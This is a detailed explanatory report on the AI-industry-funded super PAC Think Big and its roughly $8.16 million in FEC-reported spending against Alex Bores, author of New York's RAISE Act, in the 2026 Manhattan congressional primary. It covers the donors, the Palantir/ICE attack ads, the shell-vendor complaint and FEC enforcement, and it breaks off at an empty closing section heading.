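# Think Big's reported spending against Alex Bores in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District

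## The race, the super PAC and the reports it had to file

Between December 2025 and June 2026, a super PAC called Think Big reported spending about $8.16 million to defeat Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for the US House seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The total comes from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a running tally of the committee's filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He lost the primary on 23 June 2026, according to the election tracker Citation Needed. Nearly all of Think Big's money came from a larger super PAC, Leading the Future, whose main donors are investors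 and executives in the AI industry.

### The seat and the law

The seat was open because Jerry Nadler was stepping down. The district is overwhelmingly Democratic, so the primary would in practice choose the next member of Congress. Four days before the vote, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) described Bores and Micah Lasher as something like the front-runners. Lasher, an Assembly member like Bores, had worked for both Nadler and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him. The other candidates included George Conway, a former Republican lawyer who had become one of Donald Trump's sharpest critics; Jack Schlossberg, an influencer and activist who is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy; and Nina Schwalbe, a health researcher.

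Bores won his Assembly seat in 2022 after nearly a decade in the technology industry. While he was campaigning on his best-known bill, the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed a yearly independent audit and a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

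The remaining duties are mainly to disclose and report. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell a state office about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

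Bores calls this the strongest AI-safety law in the country, which is arguable. According to Cooley's comparison, New York requires developers to report most incidents within 72 hours, against 15 days under California's similar law, and sets higher penalties for repeat violations, but the amendments removed the whistleblower protections that California has. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers did not yet have to comply with it at the time of the primary.

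### Where Think Big's money came from

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that presses for disclosure in campaign finance, summarized the committee's finances in a complaint it sent to the FEC in May 2026. Although the complaint is an accuser's account, its donation figures come from the committees' own filings. By late April 2026 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had given $50 million. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna Brockman had each given $12.5 million, and the AI search company Perplexity had given $100,000. About four fifths of this money came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

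Up to that point Leading the Future had reported no election advertising of its own. It passed money to two other super PACs, which bought the advertisements. American Mission, which registered on 20 August 2025, works in Republican races. Think Big registered on 15 October 2025 to support Democrats who share its "pro-AI" outlook and oppose those who do not. Think Big's treasurer, Josh Vlasto, also runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt. Common Dreams describes Vlasto as a Democratic strategist who once worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and Moffatt as a leading Republican strategist. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which promotes the industry more broadly and whose spending does not appear in Think Big's reports.

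The complaint includes the first $10 million that Think Big received from Leading the Future. Another $10 million followed in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). According to Transformer's tally, Leading the Future had given $24.5 million of the $25.03 million that Think Big had raised by 14 October, or about 98 percent. If all three figures are right, the last $4.5 million arrived after June, too late for the Manhattan race. The only other large donor was Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor (not the candidate George Conway), who gave $500,000.

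In the same tally, Bores is the only Democrat Think Big opposed. The committee supported sixteen others, spending no more than $1.43 million on any of them.

### Why Bores

The organizers of Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Fairshake had spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost (Fortune, 2025). On 17 November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. In a statement, its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI (Newsio, *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*, 2025).

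More broadly, the group has said it wants to elect members of both parties who favor federal AI policy, so that companies do not face different rules in each state, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). In Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Vlasto and Moffatt said they judge candidates by their commitment to a "national regulatory framework" that creates jobs and protects users. On this account, they opposed Bores because he had regulated AI at the state level.

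In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, an article he published a week before the primary, Bores (2026) argued instead that the money was a warning to other politicians. He wrote that the group's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him, and predicted that his defeat would frighten legislators in every statehouse away from the subject.

The two explanations are compatible. Defeating Bores would not repeal the RAISE Act, but it would keep him out of Congress, where the network says AI law belongs. A group that wanted a single federal standard on its own terms would have reason to keep out a legislator likely to press for a stricter one. It would also benefit if his defeat scared lawmakers in other states. Campaign-finance reports don't include motives, so how much each one mattered is a question for the people who made the decision.

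Bores says a caller told him on 16 November that the group would spend "millions" against him, and that three weeks later the figure became "at least $10 million". His campaign has elsewhere given the figure as $10 million, without "at least". *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces one such passage. Think Big's reported total of $8.16 million is below $10 million, but the pledge came from the network as a whole, so the gap does not by itself prove that the network spent less than it promised.

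### Fast reports and regular reports

Think Big's spending against Bores consisted of independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that expressly call for a federal candidate's election or defeat, made without coordinating with any candidate or party. Committees itemize these payments on Schedule E, and must do so within days when the sums are large enough.

Through the twentieth day before an election, a committee must file a report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures on that election total $10,000 in a calendar year, and again each time it spends another $10,000, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports* page. The rule also applies in non-election years, so spending in December 2025 on a June 2026 primary could trigger it. After the twentieth day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports* page. The FEC's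 *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods* shows that the 48-hour period for New York's primary ended on 3 June and the 24-hour period ran from 4 to 21 June. Advertisements that first appeared on 22 June or on primary day required neither a 48-hour nor a 24-hour report.

A committee's deadline for reporting an advertisement is counted from the day the ad reaches the public, regardless of when the committee pays for it. The committee must file by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day afterward, or on the next day in the final weeks before the election.

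The committee must list every expenditure from its fast reports again on the Schedule E filed with its next regular report. Think Big files regular reports monthly in 2026, so anyone who adds the fast reports to the monthly ones counts the money twice. On 14 February, for example, Think Big reported three payments against Bores totaling $197,616.73. Those payments also belong in the monthly report covering February, and counting them in both places would give $395,233.46.

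The monthly reports also include operating expenses, which Schedule E leaves out. By the Campaign Legal Center's count, Think Big had spent $1.73 million on operating expenses and $4.99 million on independent expenditures by late April. Its payments included research and polling, some of which may have concerned Bores. The $8.16 million does not include any operating expenses.

### One line of Schedule E

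Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a 24-hour report dated 10 June, has three entries about Bores.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payee | Lantern Production Consultants LLC |
| Mailing address | 1344 Disc Drive #3038, Sparks, Nevada |
| Purpose of expenditure | Cable / streaming advertising |
| Amount | $244,444.44 |
| Dates of payment and of distribution | 8 June and 9 June 2026 |
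| Candidate | Alexander Bores |
| Support or oppose | Oppose |
| Office and election | House, New York, District 12; 2026 primary |
| Year-to-date figure | $6,463,163.08 |

The payee is the person or company that receives the committee's money. Here it is the firm that Think Big named for all its independent expenditures up to late April. One of the two dates is when the committee paid or contracted to pay, and the other is when the advertisement was released. The 8 June date is probably the payment or contract date, because a report on 10 June would have missed the deadline for an advertisement released on the 8th. At the foot of the page, Vlasto certifies under penalty of perjury that Think Big did not coordinate the spending with any candidate or party.

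The year-to-date figure on the line is a running total for the whole race. On its *Independent expenditures* page, the FEC tells committees to combine money spent for one candidate with money spent against an opponent. This does not affect the figure here, because Think Big reported no spending in support of any of Bores's rivals. The total restarts each January, so the 2026 figures omit anything the committee spent in December 2025.

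Think Big did not fill in the year-to-date field the same way each time. In the June report, the figure rises on each line by the amount of that payment. In an earlier *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), dated 14 February, all three Bores lines show $1,217,293.68, evidently the total after the whole batch, although the payments range from $11,111.11 to $113,611.11. The safe method is to add up the individual amounts and check the sum against the latest year-to-date figure.

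Schedule E has no field for the text of an advertisement. A committee need not attach a script or recording, give the title, or name the channels and websites that carried it. Naming the medium is enough for the purpose field, since the FEC (2016) instructions give "radio, television, newspaper" as model answers. The entry also does not show which other firms, if any, the payee hired to do the work. The entry above shows that Think Big paid almost $250,000 for cable and streaming advertisements against Bores two weeks before the primary, but not whether those advertisements mentioned AI.

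## December 2025 to March 2026: the first $2.4 million and the Palantir advertisements

Think Big's first reported payment against Bores is dated 10 December 2025, more than six months before the primary. The 21 payments dated through the end of March total about $2.42 million, or 30 percent of what the committee eventually spent against him. In the table, the dates and amounts come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and the purposes from the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026).

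| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Dec 2025 | $118,350 | Digital media placement and production |
| 23 Jan 2026 | $326,003 | Cable, digital and print advertising |
| 29 Jan | $81,648 | Direct mail |
| 30 Jan | $60,000 | Text messages |
| 30 Jan | $124,772 | Digital advertising and production |
| 4 Feb | $81,623 | Direct mail |
| 4 Feb | $231,969 | Cable advertising and production |
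| 6 Feb | $113,661 | Digital advertising and production |
| 13 Feb | $113,611 | Digital advertising and production |
| 13 Feb | $11,111 | Digital advertising |
| 13 Feb | $72,895 | Direct mail |
| 13 Feb | $81,623 | Direct mail |
| 20 Feb | $116,136 | Digital advertising and production |
| 20 Feb | $98,752 | Cable advertising and production |
| 2 Mar | $35,000 | Digital media production |
| 2 Mar | $171,136 | Digital media placement |
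| 2 Mar | $111,136 | Print advertising |
| 11 Mar | $50,000 | Text messages |
| 16 Mar | $256,692 | Digital advertising and production |
| 16 Mar | $83,799 | Print advertising |
| 27 Mar | $79,641 | Cable advertising and production |
| **Total** | **$2,419,558** | |

Nine of the payments, worth $1,060,469, were for digital advertising alone. Think Big also spent $410,362 on cable, $317,789 on direct mail, $194,935 on print and $110,000 on text messages. The 23 January payment covered cable, digital and print, and the filing doesn't give separate amounts, so digital advertising made up between 44 and 57 percent of the total.

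The text-message figure may be too low. On 27 February Think Big made three more payments, totaling $600,024, for "texting services". The Campaign Legal Center classes these payments as overhead, so the filings don't show whether any of the messages were about Bores.

### The report of 14 February

The fast report that Think Big filed on 14 February can be used to check part of this list. Its three payments against Bores, all dated 13 February, were $113,611.11 for digital advertising and production, $11,111.11 for digital advertising, and $72,894.51 for direct mail. Subtracting their total, $197,616.73, from the year-to-date figure of $1,217,293.68 leaves $1,019,676.95 that Think Big must have counted against Bores earlier in 2026.

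The seven payments in the table from 23 January to 6 February add up to $1,019,676, within a dollar of the reported figure. But the table lists four payments dated 13 February, and the report lists only three. The missing payment is $81,623 for direct mail, the same amount as a mail payment on 4 February. If Think Big had counted both mail payments, the year-to-date figure would have been about $1,298,917.

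One possible explanation is that Think Big paid for a mailing on 13 February and reported it only once it went out, since the reporting deadline depends on the release date. But the committee didn't always wait for the release to report its spending, because the same report includes two advertisements in Illinois races with a release date of 16 February.

It is also possible that someone entered the 4 February mailing twice. The matching amounts are weak evidence of that, because Think Big often paid the same price more than once. Its 14 February report lists $555,568.06 four times, twice for each of two Illinois candidates, and the running totals include every payment. The 29 January mail payment, $81,648, is $25 more than each of the two disputed ones, and Think Big paid a separate $25 "payment processing fee" on 13 February. The three payments therefore look like three mailings at one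 price, with a fee added to the first.

The most likely explanation therefore seems to be a further mailing that was included in a later report, but no known amendment confirms or rules this out. Both payments were still in the FEC's data on 30 April, when the Campaign Legal Center searched for the most recent version of each report. If one is a duplicate, the total through March falls to $2,337,935, and the total for the whole race falls by 1 percent.

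The grand total on the last page of the February report, $2,419,888.97, is close to the $2,419,558 in the table only by coincidence. The grand total covers a single batch of payments in three races, and more than 90% of it went to support the two candidates in Illinois.

### What the advertisements said

Schedule E does not include the advertisements' wording, but press coverage does. The December advertisement was openly about AI. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) describes it as a 42-second attack on the RAISE Act, which the advertisement called a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would crush innovation and cost New York jobs. Another line, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025), was "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress."

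The advertisement also tied Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members think advanced AI could threaten human survival. The advertisement showed a newspaper story about a fundraiser for Governor Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and some effective altruists had attended, then a picture of Sam Bankman-Fried in prison. Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to the movement before he was convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency business. Vlasto said the aim was to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem, meaning people who expect AI to end in disaster.

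Think Big paid for this advertisement nine days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, amid rumors that she might weaken it. The advertisement may have been meant for officials in Albany as well as for voters. The network told CNN that this advertisement and one in Texas were the "opening phase" of a seven-figure campaign in the two primaries (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The Texas advertisement, which supported a Republican, did not mention AI directly.

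Six weeks later, Think Big switched the subject of its advertising to Bores's former employer, Palantir, which sells software that brings together an organization's scattered data so that it can be searched and analyzed. Its customers include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. The new advertisement claimed that Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE". A clip in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026) goes on to claim that he was "enabling ICE and powering their deportations", and ends with "ICE is powered by Bores's tech."

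This was a damaging charge in a heavily Democratic district. ICE raids were leading the news, and federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis that month. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* reports that Vlasto said the issue would be "potent" in a Democratic primary and that the group runs whatever campaign is most effective. Before the first advertisement came out, Bores had predicted that because polls showed wide support for AI safety rules, his opponents would attack him on another issue.

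Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group on the other side of the regulation debate, argued in the same article that the sequence was planned. In his view, the first advertisement was meant to show legislators what had provoked its sponsor, and the second was meant to show how much damage the sponsor could do. Vlasto's explanation is simpler and is enough to explain the change of subject. But a group that wanted to frighten other legislators would also choose its most effective attack, so we can't tell from the advertisements whether Billen or Vlasto is right.

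### Which payment bought which message

Only two of the 21 payments can be matched to a particular advertisement with any confidence. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* links the December advertisement to nearly $120,000 in spending, which must be the $118,350 payment, since Think Big reported no other that month. It links the first Palantir advertisement to $326,000. That payment was dated 23 January, a Friday, which fits the Bores campaign's complaint that Think Big bought the airtime late on a Friday. The payment also covered print, so the television and digital advertisement probably cost somewhat less.

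The other 19 payments, worth $1,975,205, have no clear match. At the start of February, for example, Leading the Future released a spot on social media about Palantir employees who had donated to Bores. Either of the digital payments made on 30 January and 6 February could have paid for it, or neither. Bores had already said that Palantir employees gave $15,200 on the first day of his campaign, a little over 1 percent of the $1.2 million he raised that day. The $15,200 excludes donations from former employees.

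The main Palantir advertisement also seems to have had more than one version. *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, a February CNN report by Wright, quotes the lines "while ICE is in our communities" and "Manhattan is smarter than that", which are missing from the clip on Klein's show. The quotes and the clip may come from separate advertisements or from different parts of one. Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee* quotes another line, that Bores "should never, ever be in Congress", but doesn't say where it ran.

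Less is known about the mail and text messages. Developments Today, summarizing a Fast Company article, says Palantir employees were using a Slack channel to share campaign materials they had received. Some of the mail or texts may therefore have been about Palantir too, but this account is second-hand and doesn't quote the materials.

Think Big likely spent much of the $1.98 million on the Palantir message. The New York Times column *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs* (24 February 2026) described the Palantir ad as recent, and Klein was still playing it in April. But only the $118,350 from December, about 5 percent of the total, can be tied to a message about AI.

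### Bores's record at Palantir

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014 and left in March 2019, by which time he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance*. Palantir's work for ICE began before he arrived and continued after he left.

The dispute within Palantir concerned two parts of ICE: Homeland Security Investigations, which handles cases such as drug and human trafficking, and Enforcement and Removal Operations, which carries out deportations. Early in Donald Trump's first term, Palantir said it would work only with Homeland Security Investigations. In 2017, the Intercept reported that the deportation branch also had access to the case-management system Palantir had built. People inside and outside the company called on it to drop the contract. ICE renewed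 it in August 2019, five months after Bores left.

Bores says he never worked on that contract. His projects were for agencies including the Department of Justice, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On The Ezra Klein Show, he said his Justice Department contract was limited to three types of case that both sides had to agree on. In early 2017, officials in the new administration proposed the opioid epidemic, violent crime and civil immigration. He said he accepted the opioid work, accepted the violent crime work with a condition, and refused the immigration work. This account comes from Bores and a campaign spokesperson, who gave City & State the same outline.

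Bores is also named on a 2018 patent for a database system. The patent could matter more than his job title, because software written for one customer may end up in a product sold to another. His campaign told City & State that the software was for reading loan data files from large banks under the Justice Department contract, and that Palantir did not use it in its work with ICE. No public evidence contradicts this, but an outsider would need Palantir's internal records to confirm it.

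His reason for leaving is harder to check. Bores says he objected to the ICE work internally and quit when executives decided to renew the contract without a ban on using the software for deportations. The contract was renewed after he left, which fits his account if, as he says, employees knew of the decision in advance. His campaign says he also turned down stock options and refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement. But critics had been raising the issue publicly for two years before he left, and he lined up a job at another company before quitting. When City & State asked how he had objected, he described only conversations with colleagues.

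In February, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) cast doubt on Bores's explanation for leaving Palantir. As Klein summarized the story, the human resources department had warned Bores about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker days before he left, and he had cited burnout and travel in his exit interview. Bores denied that he had faced a harassment claim or been disciplined. He said he had retold something that happened at work, and that the department dropped the matter after one conversation. He also said that he had been interviewing for other jobs for months by then, and that Palantir executives had told the reporter about the exit interview but the reporter did not have the notes. Bores could have been burned out and also objected to the ICE contract, so even accurate notes might not settle why he left.

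The advertisement's main claim was about what Bores built and sold, so these disputes about his motives don't affect it. The amount of money is plausible for a technology worker over four years, although his pay is not public. No public evidence shows that he built or sold anything for ICE. "ICE is powered by Bores's tech" is a still stronger claim, because it is in the present tense and he left Palantir in 2019. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025) describes how the company's part in deportations has grown since then. Current and former employees told Fast Company that the advertisement was highly deceptive for this reason, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026).

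Think Big could have made the narrower, accurate charge that Bores rose to a senior job at a company that served ICE and stayed for more than a year after the Intercept's report. The advertisement instead made a claim about his own work that the record doesn't support.

### The cease-and-desist letter and Joe Lonsdale

Bores's campaign responded over the weekend of 24 January by sending a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big and letters to the television stations. City & State reported that the campaign called the claims "false and defamatory" and said they had harmed his professional standing and his candidacy. The campaign also accused Think Big of buying the airtime too late on Friday for stations to pull the advertisement before Monday.

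Vlasto defended the advertisement in a statement, accusing Bores of hypocrisy for attacking "the very systems" he had spent years working inside. He called on Bores to disclose everything he had worked on at Palantir, whether ICE had used any of it, and what the company had paid him. The statement did not name any ICE project that Bores had worked on, and it asked him for information that the advertisement had already claimed to give voters.

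Bores made his own charge of hypocrisy. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among the initial backers of Leading the Future, the political network attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir. In a statement to CNN, Bores said the group's backers had profited from the ICE contract and were using the proceeds to lie about him.

Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, and not to Think Big. The filings support him. American Mission reported $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, which Lonsdale appears to control, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Neither Think Big nor Leading the Future reported him as a donor. On the reported figures, Klein was therefore wrong to describe a Palantir co-founder as one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Even the $250,000 given to American Mission equals only about 0.2 percent of the $125.1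 million that Leading the Future's main donors had given by late April. CNN also corrected its report to say that Palantir's current executives are not among the group's donors.

Still, the separation between the committees is mostly a matter of accounting, since Leading the Future funds both. Lonsdale helped fund the network that ran the Palantir advertisements, although his reported money did not pay for them. The charge of hypocrisy is a fair criticism of the network, but not a fair claim about who paid for the advertisements.

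## One company named as the payee for everything

The filings show fairly clearly who funded the advertisements against Bores, but little about who made them. In its fast report of 14 February, Think Big named only one payee, Lantern Production Consultants LLC, the company in the June entry shown earlier. The rest of that June report shows that Think Big also paid Lantern for television and digital advertising. A report that Think Big (2026) filed a day later lists Lantern again, for $81,618.33 of mail. Lantern also received the payments for print advertisements and text messages, according to the Campaign Legal Center's list of the committee's spending up to late April.

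Lantern is a new company with almost no public record. Delaware registered it on 30 October 2025, fifteen days after Think Big registered with the FEC and six weeks before the first payment against Bores. Its address in Sparks, Nevada, is a branch of Postal Annex, which rents private mailboxes. When the Campaign Legal Center searched at the end of April 2026, it found no website for Lantern, no other federal committee that had reported paying it, and no sign that it had state or local committees as clients. The company may have gained clients since then.

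Besides buying advertising from Lantern, Think Big had paid the company $600,050 for polling by late April, along with smaller sums for research, several kinds of consulting and "community media engagement". One payment of $13,500, on 3 March, has no stated purpose.

A report from 10 June by another committee, BOLD America, gives more detail about payees. It lists $1,215,930.09 of spending on the primary in New York's 13th District. Sage Media Planning & Placement received $700,000 to buy television time, and Viewpoint Media received $400,000 to buy digital advertising. Deliver Strategies received an estimated $85,785.10 for mail, and Sena Kozar Strategies received $30,144.99 for production. Readers can look up who else hires each firm, but the report doesn't name the stations that sold the airtime or show how much Sage kept. It is only one report, so it can't establish what most committees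 do.

### The complaint of 5 May

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to investigate Think Big and American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC. The center's argument begins with Think Big's payments to Lantern, which totaled $6,499,447 by late April. That was 96.8 percent of the committee's spending and included all of its independent expenditures.

American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group LLC $4,152,882, about 95 percent of its spending. The complaint gives 94.4 percent, which leaves out $29,879 of overhead. Delaware registered Summit Ridge on the same day as Lantern, and its address is also a mail center, in Reno. Its only other known client is American Mission Florida, a state committee that Leading the Future funds entirely.

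Polling, direct mail, television and text messaging are specialized trades, and the Campaign Legal Center argues that a company only weeks old was unlikely to supply them all. It concludes that other firms did the work and that Lantern and Summit Ridge passed the money on to them. It also says that people associated with Leading the Future "almost certainly" helped create and run both companies.

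The shared registration date is good evidence that the companies have a common origin, because two unrelated vendors, each serving one half of the same network, would be unlikely to register on the same day. The date is weaker evidence about who controls them, since an outside consultant could have set up both. The public record doesn't show whether either company has officers or employees of its own.

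No one outside the network knows why it would want to hide its vendors. The Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the vendors may have wanted to avoid scrutiny for working against AI regulation. It also suggests that they may have feared losing business by joining a bipartisan effort, because politicians press vendors to work for only one party.

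### When a committee must name sub-vendors

Committees often hire firms that hire others, which is legal. Federal law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but ordinarily not sub-vendors, the firms that its payee pays in turn. The FEC explained this in Advisory Opinion 1983-25, which concerned Walter Mondale's presidential campaign.

The FEC allowed the Mondale campaign to list only its media firm, for several reasons. The firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it. The two had negotiated their contract at arm's length, as independent parties each looking after its own interests. The firm also did not have to devote its full efforts to the campaign and expected to have other clients.

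Three later cases show the limits of the exception. In the first, Steve Stockman's campaign paid Political Won Stop, a firm that a campaign official had started. The firm operated from the campaign's headquarters and worked mainly for Stockman. The FEC found probable cause to believe that the campaign had broken the law by not listing the vendors the firm paid, and reached a settlement in 1998.

In the second case, Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, used his media firm to pay a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke. Jenkins admitted he wanted to keep the company's name out of his reports. The media firm had no part in the phone-bank work, so the FEC treated it as a conduit for the money.

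The third case concerned Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which paid an Iowa state senator, Kent Sorenson, through one of its vendors. Sorenson and the campaign believed that state law barred him from taking money for his support. He did no work for the vendor, so the FEC concluded that the campaign should have named him as the payee. The FEC's lawyers also noted that the vendor's only principal held a position in the campaign.

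By these standards, the complaint against Think Big is strongest on whether Lantern had other clients, since nobody could find any and Lantern didn't advertise for them. The evidence that Lantern lacks independence is more circumstantial. In the Stockman and Bachmann cases, the FEC could identify someone with a role in both the campaign and the vendor, and Jenkins confessed. Nobody has publicly identified anyone who works for Lantern, let alone someone who also works for Think Big. The Campaign Legal Center does allege such a link in a separate complaint against a super PAC called Lead Left, whose treasurer incorporated one of its two payees.

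The complaint could still pass the first stage despite this gap. To open an investigation, the FEC needs only "reason to believe" that someone broke the law, which means enough evidence to make an inquiry worthwhile. An investigation is the most likely way to find out who runs Lantern.

### The Trump precedent

Think Big does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly, but it could base a defense on how the FEC handled a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign (MUR 7784, for "matter under review").

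In July 2020 the Campaign Legal Center accused two Trump committees of failing to report payments to sub-vendors. The sum at issue was more than three quarters of a billion dollars, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC* (2024). The money had gone through American Made Media Consultants, which campaign officials had apparently created, and a firm owned by Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager. Those firms' ties to the campaign were closer than any yet shown between Lantern and Think Big.

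The FEC's lawyers recommended an investigation, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Challenging the FEC's Dismissal of Campaign Finance Disclosure Violations*. In May 2022 the commissioners split 3–3, one vote short of the four they needed, and then voted 4–2 to close the file.

The three commissioners who opposed an investigation wrote that a committee must report sub-vendors only if its payee is "merely a conduit" for the money. On that view, Think Big could defend its reports by showing that Lantern did real work, such as choosing and supervising the firms that made the ads. It would matter much less that Lantern had only one client. The commissioners also called the rules uncertain, partly because the Campaign Legal Center had itself petitioned the FEC in 2021 to expand them. The group replies that its petition concerned situations the existing rule doesn't cover.

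In the Stockman case, the FEC relied on the close ties between the firm and the campaign, which supports the Campaign Legal Center here. But three commissioners can block an investigation even if they have misread the precedents, and so far the courts have let them.

The Campaign Legal Center sued over the Trump decision and lost. In January 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that courts cannot review a dismissal when the commissioners who blocked the case cited prosecutorial discretion (FEC, 2024), which is an agency's freedom to decide which cases deserve its limited resources. The group asked the full court to rehear the case, but that request has been on hold since October 2024 while the court considers a related case, *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2024).

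Several judges were skeptical of the rule against review at the argument in February 2025, Sullivan (2025) reported for Law360. The court still had not ruled more than sixteen months later, according to Reason's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?*, and no later decision is known. If the judges abandon the rule, the Campaign Legal Center could more easily challenge a refusal to investigate Think Big.

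### An agency without a quorum

The FEC could not have opened an investigation into Think Big by early December 2026. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement actions, and it had lost its quorum in April 2025, a year before the complaint arrived. On 7 December 2026 it had two commissioners, both Democrats, and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson.

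The commission has only four members, so an investigation would need a unanimous vote. The three commissioners who wrote the 2022 statement have left, so the outcome could depend on whether the new Republican members share their view.

Campaign-finance law stays in force while the FEC lacks a quorum, and the FEC can enforce it once it has enough members again (Garrett 2025, Congressional Research Service). The time limit for seeking civil penalties is five years, so even the first payments against Bores should remain open to enforcement until late 2030.

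### A possible 10 percent commission

The amounts are one clue to how Think Big paid for its advertising. Several end in repeating digits, such as $11,111.11 and $244,444.44, as happens when a round number is divided by 0.9. For example, a firm that wanted to spend $220,000 on airtime and keep 10 percent of the total price as its commission would have to charge $220,000 ÷ 0.9, or $244,444.44, and would keep $24,444.44.

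The three fast reports contain seven payments against Bores:

| Report | Stated purpose | Amount | 90 percent of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Feb | Digital advertising / production | $113,611.11 | $102,250.00 |
| 14 Feb | Digital advertising | $11,111.11 | $10,000.00 |
| 14 Feb | Direct mail | $72,894.51 | $65,605.06 |
| 10 June | Digital advertising | $23,333.33 | $21,000.00 |
| 10 June | Cable / streaming advertising | $244,444.44 | $220,000.00 |
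| 10 June | Television advertising | $7,888.89 | $7,100.00 |
| 11 June | Direct mail | $81,618.33 | $73,456.50 |

For all five advertising payments, 90 percent of the amount is a multiple of $50. Only about one in 5,556 amounts would do this by chance, so five matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the remaining 10 percent was a commission, it came to about $40,039 on these five payments. The same calculation doesn't give round numbers for the two mail payments, but it rarely would for printing and postage bills, so the figures don't show whether mail carried a commission too.

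Some of the rounded amounts in the Campaign Legal Center's list fit the same pattern if you subtract $25, which is what Think Big paid as a "payment processing fee" in February. For example, the $111,136 it paid for print advertising on 2 March is $100,000 ÷ 0.9, plus $25.

A commission is the most natural explanation, but the filings don't mention one. The 10 percent could instead be a flat charge for production or administration. The pattern also doesn't hold for all of Think Big's advertising. The 10 June report lists $257,785.23 for digital advertising in support of Representative Joseph Morelle, and 90 percent of that is not a round number. It would therefore be a guess to say that 10 percent of the $8.16 million spent against Bores, or about $816,000, went to commissions.

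Proof of a commission wouldn't settle the complaint either. An ordinary advertising agency might earn its money from commissions, but a shell company could add the same percentage to its bills and pass it on to the agency that did the work.

Think Big's reports don't list who wrote and filmed the advertisements, which firms placed them, or how much each firm kept. Without those names, it is harder to check for illegal coordination, which can happen when a super PAC and a candidate use the same vendor. Readers can't tell from these reports whether any of Lantern's sub-vendors also worked for a rival of Bores, though no public evidence suggests that one did.

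## The reports of the last weeks, and the result

Think Big reported about half of its $8.16 million of spending against Bores in the last three weeks of the campaign.

### How the total reached $8.16 million

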